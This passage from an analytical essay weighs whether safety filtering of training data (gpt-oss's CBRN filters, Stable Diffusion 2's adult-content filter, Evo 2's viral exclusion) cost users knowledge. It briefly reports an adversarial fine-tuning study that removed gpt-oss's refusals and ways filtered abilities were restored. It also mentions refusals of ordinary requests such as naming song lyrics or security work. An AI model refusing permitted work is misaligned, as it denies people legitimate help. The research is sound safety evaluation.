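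The choice of training data probably explains more. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes a mostly English dataset "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge." Sean Goedecke, an engineer at GitHub, suspected the data was narrower than that. His blog post *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, which the Hacker News thread discusses, compares gpt-oss with Microsoft's Phi models. Microsoft trained those on synthetic data (text that other models had written) and curated textbooks, and they did better on benchmarks than in everyday use.

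Goedecke had no inside information, but he bet that Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the Phi project before joining OpenAI, had worked on gpt-oss. The model card lists Bubeck as a contributor. That makes Goedecke's theory somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't show what Bubeck did or what the training data contained. The card's description of the data doesn't mention synthetic text. Others who suspected synthetic data thought OpenAI had used it to avoid copyright trouble. In phil111's view, OpenAI made the models ignorant to protect ChatGPT from competition, though he admits this may be paranoia.

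### Why a biology filter doesn't explain it

Sitcom casts are unrelated to biological weapons, and to make a model forget a famous one by accident, the filter would have to remove nearly every page that mentions it. Suppose the cast of *Two and a Half Men* appears on 1,000 pages. Even if the filter removed 8.42% of them, the share of all documents that O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list removed, about 916 would remain. A filter could easily remove a fact that appears in only three virology papers, but users weren't complaining about facts like that.

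A second argument is that gpt-oss reused GPT-4o's filters, yet phil111, who calls gpt-oss ignorant, cites GPT-4o as a model full of popular knowledge. If the filters worked in roughly the same way on both models, they can't have made gpt-oss ignorant of television.

The strengths and weaknesses of gpt-oss are also the opposite of what a careless biology filter would produce, which should damage biology and medicine first. According to phil111, gpt-oss-20b answered all his science and technology questions correctly, including very hard ones. On HealthBench, which uses realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6, close to OpenAI's larger o3 model and well above GPT-4o and o4-mini. This is fairly good evidence that the filter did no great harm to everyday medicine, but much weaker evidence about virology research, which a health conversation would rarely cover.

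Some users in phil111's thread replied that a small model should look up trivia instead of memorizing it. He answered that retrieval makes a system slower and more complicated, and doesn't give a model what it needs to write stories, where a joke or metaphor may connect facts that nobody thought to look up. According to a comment in Zvi's roundup, a model also has to know enough to realize when it should look something up. Both objections also apply to O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that developers give trusted users a database of the removed knowledge. A virologist would know better than most users which facts to request, but the model might still miss connections between them.

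### Invented answers

In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b failed to answer 83.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 94% of those and declined the rest. When o4-mini failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 98% of the time. So gpt-oss-120b didn't guess more readily than o4-mini on this test, and its slightly higher hallucination rate came from knowing less.

PersonQA gives a different result. When gpt-oss-120b didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for o4-mini. If it had guessed only as often as o4-mini, its hallucination rate would have been about 39% instead of 49%. By this estimate, about 10 points of the 13-point gap between the models come from more guessing and about 3 from less knowledge. Guessing depends largely on training after pretraining, as Kalai and colleagues argue, so changing the pretraining data would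 not necessarily have reduced it.

Refusal training can also produce wrong answers. According to Zvi's roundup, gpt-oss-120b sometimes tries to avoid naming a song whose lyrics a user has typed, and goes through wrong alternatives before giving up. Someone who saw only the final response might conclude that the model lacked knowledge of the song.

Faulty hosting may explain other bad answers. People often use open models through outside companies, and some of these companies had set up gpt-oss badly. Håvard Ihle, who tested the models on his WeirdML benchmark, got 35.5% from gpt-oss-120b with one choice of provider and 40.2% with another. For gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 30.0% and 35.9%. Each pair of scores came from the same model, so neither training data nor size can explain the difference. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face cited the hosting problems when he urged people not to judge the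 models too quickly.

VentureBeat estimated that opinion of the models was split almost evenly between favorable and unfavorable. In *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, Willison (2025) called them "very impressive." He praised their performance on reasoning benchmarks and how little hardware they needed, but a model can have both strengths and still be bad at television trivia.

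In the complaints that Zvi and VentureBeat collected, no one reported missing biology knowledge, the gap the filter was supposed to create. But the testers mostly tried coding, poetry, trivia and lyrics, so the absence of such complaints is weak evidence that the filter did not make the model less useful to biologists.

### What the fine-tuning study found

Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how much biological ability a well-funded attacker could get from gpt-oss-120b. They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, trained it to search the web and gave it extra biology data. The resulting model scored below o3 on all but one of their own biology tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high biological risk. It generally matched or slightly beat the best open-weight models of the time, but it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory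 procedures.

The filter evidently hadn't kept gpt-oss from learning general biology. But the model could use a web browser to look up facts that the filter had removed, so it's hard to tell how much it had learned in training. Even a perfect filter might make little difference to such a test.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini to see whether halving the biology datasets for gpt-oss had made a difference. The two models had similar scores on general benchmarks, but OpenAI hadn't halved the biology datasets for o4-mini. The researchers gave both models the same training to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better at biology. It didn't, and they concluded that the halving had no substantial effect.

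That result doesn't isolate the effect of the CBRN filter. The researchers present the comparison as a test of the halving, and if OpenAI also used the filter on o4-mini's data, comparing the two models wouldn't show its effect. The models also differ in other ways, so an unrelated advantage of gpt-oss could hide a real loss in biology. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more pretraining on the documents the filter removed might improve the model further, so the filter may have removed something useful.

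Small effects would be hard to detect. One of OpenAI's biology tests has only 108 questions, so a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about nine percentage points in each direction. Chen and colleagues' filter lowered accuracy on harmful questions by about three points, a loss that could easily go unnoticed on a test this small.

To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, as O'Brien and colleagues did with much smaller models. It would then have to test both versions with refusals removed and no web access. To separate the filter's effect from that of the halving, it would need four versions: one with neither, one with only the filter, one with only the halving, and one with both.

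Zvi's roundup gives an estimate of $420,000 to $840,000 for the computing needed to train gpt-oss-20b once. Three more versions would cost about $1.3 million to $2.5 million, which OpenAI could afford, and it wouldn't have to release the unfiltered ones. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they don't have the training data. They could train gpt-oss further on harmless biology that a crude filter might have removed by mistake, and check whether it improves more than a similar unfiltered model given the same training. Any difference could still come from something else in how the two models were built.

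### Which released models have had knowledge removed

Developers filtered pretraining data for safety before they disclosed filtering out dual-use knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a filter that targeted erotic text. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" alongside policies against content such as hate speech and instructions for harmful activities, but its account of the filtering doesn't specify whether Google removed hazardous biology information.

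More recent documents aren't necessarily more specific about hazards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future filtering. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two models that OpenAI made by training gpt-oss further to label content according to a policy, so they began with the same filtered knowledge.

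| Release | What the developer discloses | Dual-use knowledge removed? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Filtered erotic text | Not stated |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Filtered CBRN material and other harmful content | Yes |
| Gemma 3, March 2025 | Considerable safety filtering | Unclear |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters and halved some biology datasets | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, October 2025 | Further training of gpt-oss | Yes, inherited from gpt-oss |
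| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Experimented with reducing cyber capabilities during training | Attempted, by an undisclosed method |
| Beam, November 2026 | Filtered sexual content and personal data | Not stated; future filtering planned |

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are also public, but they are research models. The table leaves out OpenAI's later models, most of Anthropic's, and those of Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, any of which may have had hazardous material filtered out of their training data. Rathi and Radford's remark that most frontier developers do some basic filtering suggests that at least some of them have. The disclosures therefore give a minimum number of models with removed knowledge, but no good way to estimate the maximum.

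GPT-4o matters most for the number of complaints because it was one of the models behind ChatGPT and had far more users than gpt-oss. Many people have therefore used a model whose training data was filtered to remove CBRN material, probably without knowing it. But they could complain about the effects of that filtering only if they asked about the missing material, got an answer instead of a refusal, and noticed that the answer was wrong.

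Suppose, using invented numbers, 100 of every million requests to a filtered model depend on the missing material. The model refuses 90 of them and answers the other 10 incorrectly. If users notice six of the wrong answers and 1% of the people who notice complain in public, there would be 0.06 complaints about wrong answers per million requests, or about one per 17 million.

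## Removals that users could see in Stable Diffusion 2 and Evo 2

Removing training data has led to loud and fairly specific public complaints at least once, though they came from people making pictures. In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from text. The company had strictly filtered sexual content out of the training images, and users complained that the new version was bad at drawing people. Developers also removed data from the training set of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, by leaving out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

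Both developers announced what they had removed, so it is possible to check whether users noticed a loss and blamed the right cause. However, neither model is a chatbot, and the Stable Diffusion 2 case is about sexual images rather than dual-use knowledge.

### Stable Diffusion's missing people

Meyer (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* that Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out barely three months after the original. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says the company removed adult content with a detector made by LAION, the group behind the collection.

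The detector gives each picture a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Microsoft's copy of the model card gives the cutoff as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. Stability AI raised the cutoff to 0.98 for most of the extra training that produced version 2.1. If the score is roughly a probability, the first cutoff would remove even a picture with an 85% chance of being harmless, while the second would keep any picture with more than a 2% chance of being harmless.

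A strict filter of this kind can remove a small share of all pictures but a large share of those that show people. Suppose that 20 million of the 100 million pictures in a hypothetical dataset show people, and the filter removes 5 million pictures, nearly all from that group. The dataset shrinks by 5%, but the model trains on about a quarter fewer pictures of people.

Users objected to the policy as well as to its side effects. Whiddington reported in *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* that some called the changes censorship. The Decoder quoted a moderator of an online AI art community who argued that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, replied that users could train the model further on sexual images themselves. He added that no critic had explained why it would make sense to release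 a model trained on both sexual content and pictures of children.

Stability AI responded differently to the complaint about badly drawn people. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company said that its filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset," so users had to work harder to get similar results. After users complained, it loosened the filter to reduce false positives and trained version 2.0 further on the newly filtered data. The company said the updated model was better at anatomy and hands.

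### Did users find the right cause?

Along with the filter, version 2.0 had a new text encoder, the part that turns the user's words into numbers that guide the image. Stability AI replaced OpenAI's CLIP, which earlier versions used, with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* called this the most relevant change.

Willison (2022) observed that many old prompting tricks had stopped working, including adding the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski to improve the picture. Negative prompts, which list things the image should not contain, worked very well. Someone who reused an old prompt was therefore testing both the filter and the new encoder, and might have got a decent portrait with a prompt written for that encoder. Stability AI said people were getting "fantastic results" within days as they learned new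 ways to prompt, so the earliest complaints probably overstated the loss.

According to The Decoder, Stability AI had not selectively removed artists from the training data, but some users suspected it had when artists' names lost their effect.

Version 2.1 strengthens the case that the filter caused the badly drawn people. It kept OpenCLIP, so the encoder can't explain the improvement over 2.0. The company also reported that in version 2.0 architecture, landscapes and wildlife had improved while people had become harder to generate. A general fault in the encoder should have affected buildings too. Weights & Biases, which makes machine learning tools, attributed the poorly drawn people to the strict filter and to a wider focus on other subjects.

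But version 2.1 also had more data and more training, either of which could have improved hands. To isolate the filter's effect, Stability AI would have had to give version 2.0 the same extra training with the old filter cutoff and compare the two. It doesn't appear to have published that comparison. The best evidence is the company's statement about how many people the filter had removed from the dataset, which the company could inspect.

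The users correctly identified what had got worse, and those who blamed the filter were probably right about much of the cause. They knew about the filter because the company had announced it at launch. Without that announcement, they could still have shown that version 2.0 drew people badly, but they would have had little reason to blame the filter rather than the encoder.

The loss was also easy to demonstrate. If the old version drew an acceptable person 60% of the time and the new one 30% (again, invented figures), a user would need about 42 pictures from each to detect the difference reliably. They could generate those in an afternoon and judge each in a second or two.

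### A DNA model without human viruses

Evo 2's developers trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, to predict each one from those before it. Scientists can use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful or to propose new sequences. Arc Institute wrote in its announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), that the developers had excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. In practice they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and kept viruses that infect bacteria.

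The announcement also says that the team ensured the model "would not return productive answers to queries about these pathogens." Users get bad output rather than the refusals this wording suggests. According to BioNews, prompts for the excluded viruses produced only random DNA. This is the nearest thing in genetics to a confabulation, because random DNA looks much like a working gene to anyone who doesn't test it.

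The developers did test it. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, list four measures that Evo 2's developers used on the excluded viruses:

- Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely letters among which the model is choosing at each position. DNA has four letters, so a score near 4 means guessing.
- Mutation tests compare the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements of how well each mutant works.
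- Generation tests check how often the model can produce a viral protein.
- A check for ancestry bias looks for uneven performance on viral sequences linked to different human populations.

ScienceBlog reports that the model did no better than chance on some of these tasks, and that attempts to make it produce harmful viral proteins resulted in sequences the team called "effectively random." Wei and colleagues repeated the mutation test on human viruses with a 7-billion-parameter version. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.034 with the laboratory rankings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

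A score near zero doesn't by itself show how much excluding the viruses hurt Evo 2's performance. *The time window before biological AI spreads* says that removing them weakened both the model's grasp of viral sequences and its predictions about human viruses. That is very likely, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done with the viruses included. Viruses evolve quickly and vary enormously, so a model might predict them badly even after training on them.

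### What a matched comparison found

Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison in a different kind of model, training ESM-2 protein models with and without viral proteins at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The decline on viral proteins was greater in larger models. Rathi and Radford's medical filter also had a greater effect in larger models.

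At the largest size, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation on 31 viral mutation tests by 0.124. Results differed widely between families of viruses.

| Virus family | Tests | Change in correlation after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviruses, which include HIV | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviruses, which include dengue | 3 | −0.294 |
| Influenza and its relatives | 9 | −0.018 |
| One family of bacterial viruses | 5 | −0.010 |

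Only the drop for retroviruses is statistically secure, because three flavivirus tests are too few. The filtered model would have been much less useful to an HIV researcher, but almost as useful to an influenza researcher. The unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, and on the language-modeling test, filtering tended to do the most damage on the virus families where the models had performed best. These results come from a single training run of each model, and a model family with different strengths might show a different pattern.

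The experiment also suggests that a narrower filter could keep a model useful to some virologists. In the models with 650 million parameters, a filter limited to certain viruses did little damage to predictions about other viral families. Evo 2's developers excluded plant and animal viruses along with human ones, so plant virologists may have lost model capabilities that a filter aimed only at human viruses would have preserved.

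Both research groups found that further training on viral sequences could restore much of the missing ability at modest cost, although Maiwald and colleagues reported that the cost rose with model size. Wei and colleagues also found useful signals about viruses in Evo 2's internal activity before any further training. In a later summary, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson caution that these abilities are too modest and unreliable to be easily turned into a weapon; the correlation on the mutation test was only about 0.2.

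If users can restore the removed data, the case for the filter as a safeguard is weaker, but legitimate users also lose less, as Mostaque suggested about Stable Diffusion. A virology group with computing skills can train an open-weight model on the missing viral data, which users of a closed chatbot can't do.

### What virologists said

The clearest public complaint from virologists is in *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the exclusion of viral data from models like Evo as a "safety-driven blind spot" that leaves virologists without powerful models suited to viruses. One of the researchers is Edward Holmes, a prominent expert on viral evolution. The paper also introduces the researchers' own model, LucaVirus, so they had a reason to emphasize the gap it fills.

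Pan and colleagues also published a test of whether a model's internal activity distinguishes sequences that code for proteins from those that don't. LucaVirus was 93.8% accurate, Evo 2 was 74.3%, and the Nucleotide Transformer, another genetic model, was 74.7%. LucaVirus has a different design and received extra training on the functions of viral sequences, so its lead over Evo 2 doesn't measure the filter's effect. Pan and colleagues give several reasons why general models are poor at viruses, and safety is only one of them.

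In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 genetic models on viral tasks and classified each by the viruses in its training data. Their table shows that 38 of the 66 had no viral coverage, probably in most cases because the developers were interested in other genomes. A virologist who finds that a genetic model performs poorly on viruses would therefore have little reason to suspect a safety filter unless the developer had announced one. Ye and colleagues also retrained a small model on more diverse data and improved its performance by 67.5%, which supports the view that a lack of viral training data hurts performance.

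Other public comments were mostly about which data to exclude. Euronews (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, who helped write a proposal to restrict a small fraction of pathogen data, as saying that developers have no expert-backed guidance and must make their "best guess." Zimmer (2026) reports that Moritz Hanke, a biosecurity researcher, called the exclusion "quite commendable." The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warned, as a general argument about policy, that restricting large amounts of training data would be more likely to hinder research.

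Two readers' comments on Evo 2 show that people can discuss a removal without having seen its effects, since neither cites anything the model produced. In *Does this dataset include RNA sequencing data?*, zihuanl, a biology student, inferred from the wording of the Evo 2 paper that RNA virus genomes might be missing and asked whether they were. A commenter at Asimov Press worried instead that a large amount of viral sequence had stayed in.

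### Why few people complained about Evo 2

Announcing that Evo 2's training data excluded human viruses probably prevented many complaints, because a virologist who reads this can choose another model before wasting any time. Suitable alternatives include LucaVirus and the models in *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale*, whose training data includes human pathogens. Their developers instead limited the risk by building models that analyze sequences rather than write new ones.

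Evo 2 also has far fewer users than a chatbot. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, says the model takes significant computing resources to run and describes uses in genetics and the study of how DNA folds. Researchers doing that work don't need the model to handle human viruses, so they could use it every day without encountering the gap.

It is also possible that virologists lost little. ESM-2 was relatively poor at predicting viral proteins even though it was trained on them, and virologists have older methods for comparing sequences. However, nobody had used a version of Evo 2 trained on the excluded viruses, so virologists couldn't compare the two the way Stable Diffusion's users could compare portraits from version 2.0 with those from the previous version. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the exclusion did little harm to virology.

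### When removal shows

Three things helped people notice these removals and identify their cause: they could judge the output at a glance or by measuring it, they had a similar model without the filter, and the developer had told them about the filter.

| | Can the user judge the output? | Is there an unfiltered version? | Did the developer disclose the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Yes, at a glance | Nearly; earlier versions had a different encoder | Yes, at launch |
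| Evo 2 | Yes, with laboratory data | No, only other models | Yes, at launch |
| Physician using a chatbot | Seldom at the time | Usually not | Sometimes, in a technical document |
| Security analyst using a chatbot | Often, by running code | Usually not | Sometimes, in a technical document |

A physician is in the worst position to notice a wrong answer. An error about a rare poisoning isn't as obvious as a seven-fingered hand in a generated image, and the patient's outcome doesn't show whether the answer was right, because patients sometimes recover after bad advice and die after good advice.

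Disclosing what was removed would help the physician less than it helped virologists. Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, so a biologist can tell whether a particular virus was left out. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss, but a physician can't tell from that whether the treatment for a particular toxin was in the removed text. A developer also may not know what else its filter removed. Stability AI announced a filter for sexual content, but many of the resulting complaints were about ordinary pictures of people.

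A security analyst can check more of a model's work, for example by running a detection rule it wrote against a recording of an attack. They can also give the same task to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face's responders did after Claude blocked them. But if the model reviews a program and misses a flaw, the analyst has nothing to run, and a clean report looks the same whether the program is safe or the model never learned about that kind of flaw.

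Both professions could measure such gaps with problems whose answers are known. An analyst could plant 20 ordinary programming errors and 20 flaws of a kind that a safety filter might affect, then count how many of each the model finds. A hospital could do the same with old cases whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. A low score on the second group might only mean that those problems are harder, so the tester would also need results from another model of similar general ability. If neither model refused, and the other model did equally well on the ordinary problems but much better on the second group, the tester could reasonably suspect that the first model lacks the relevant knowledge.
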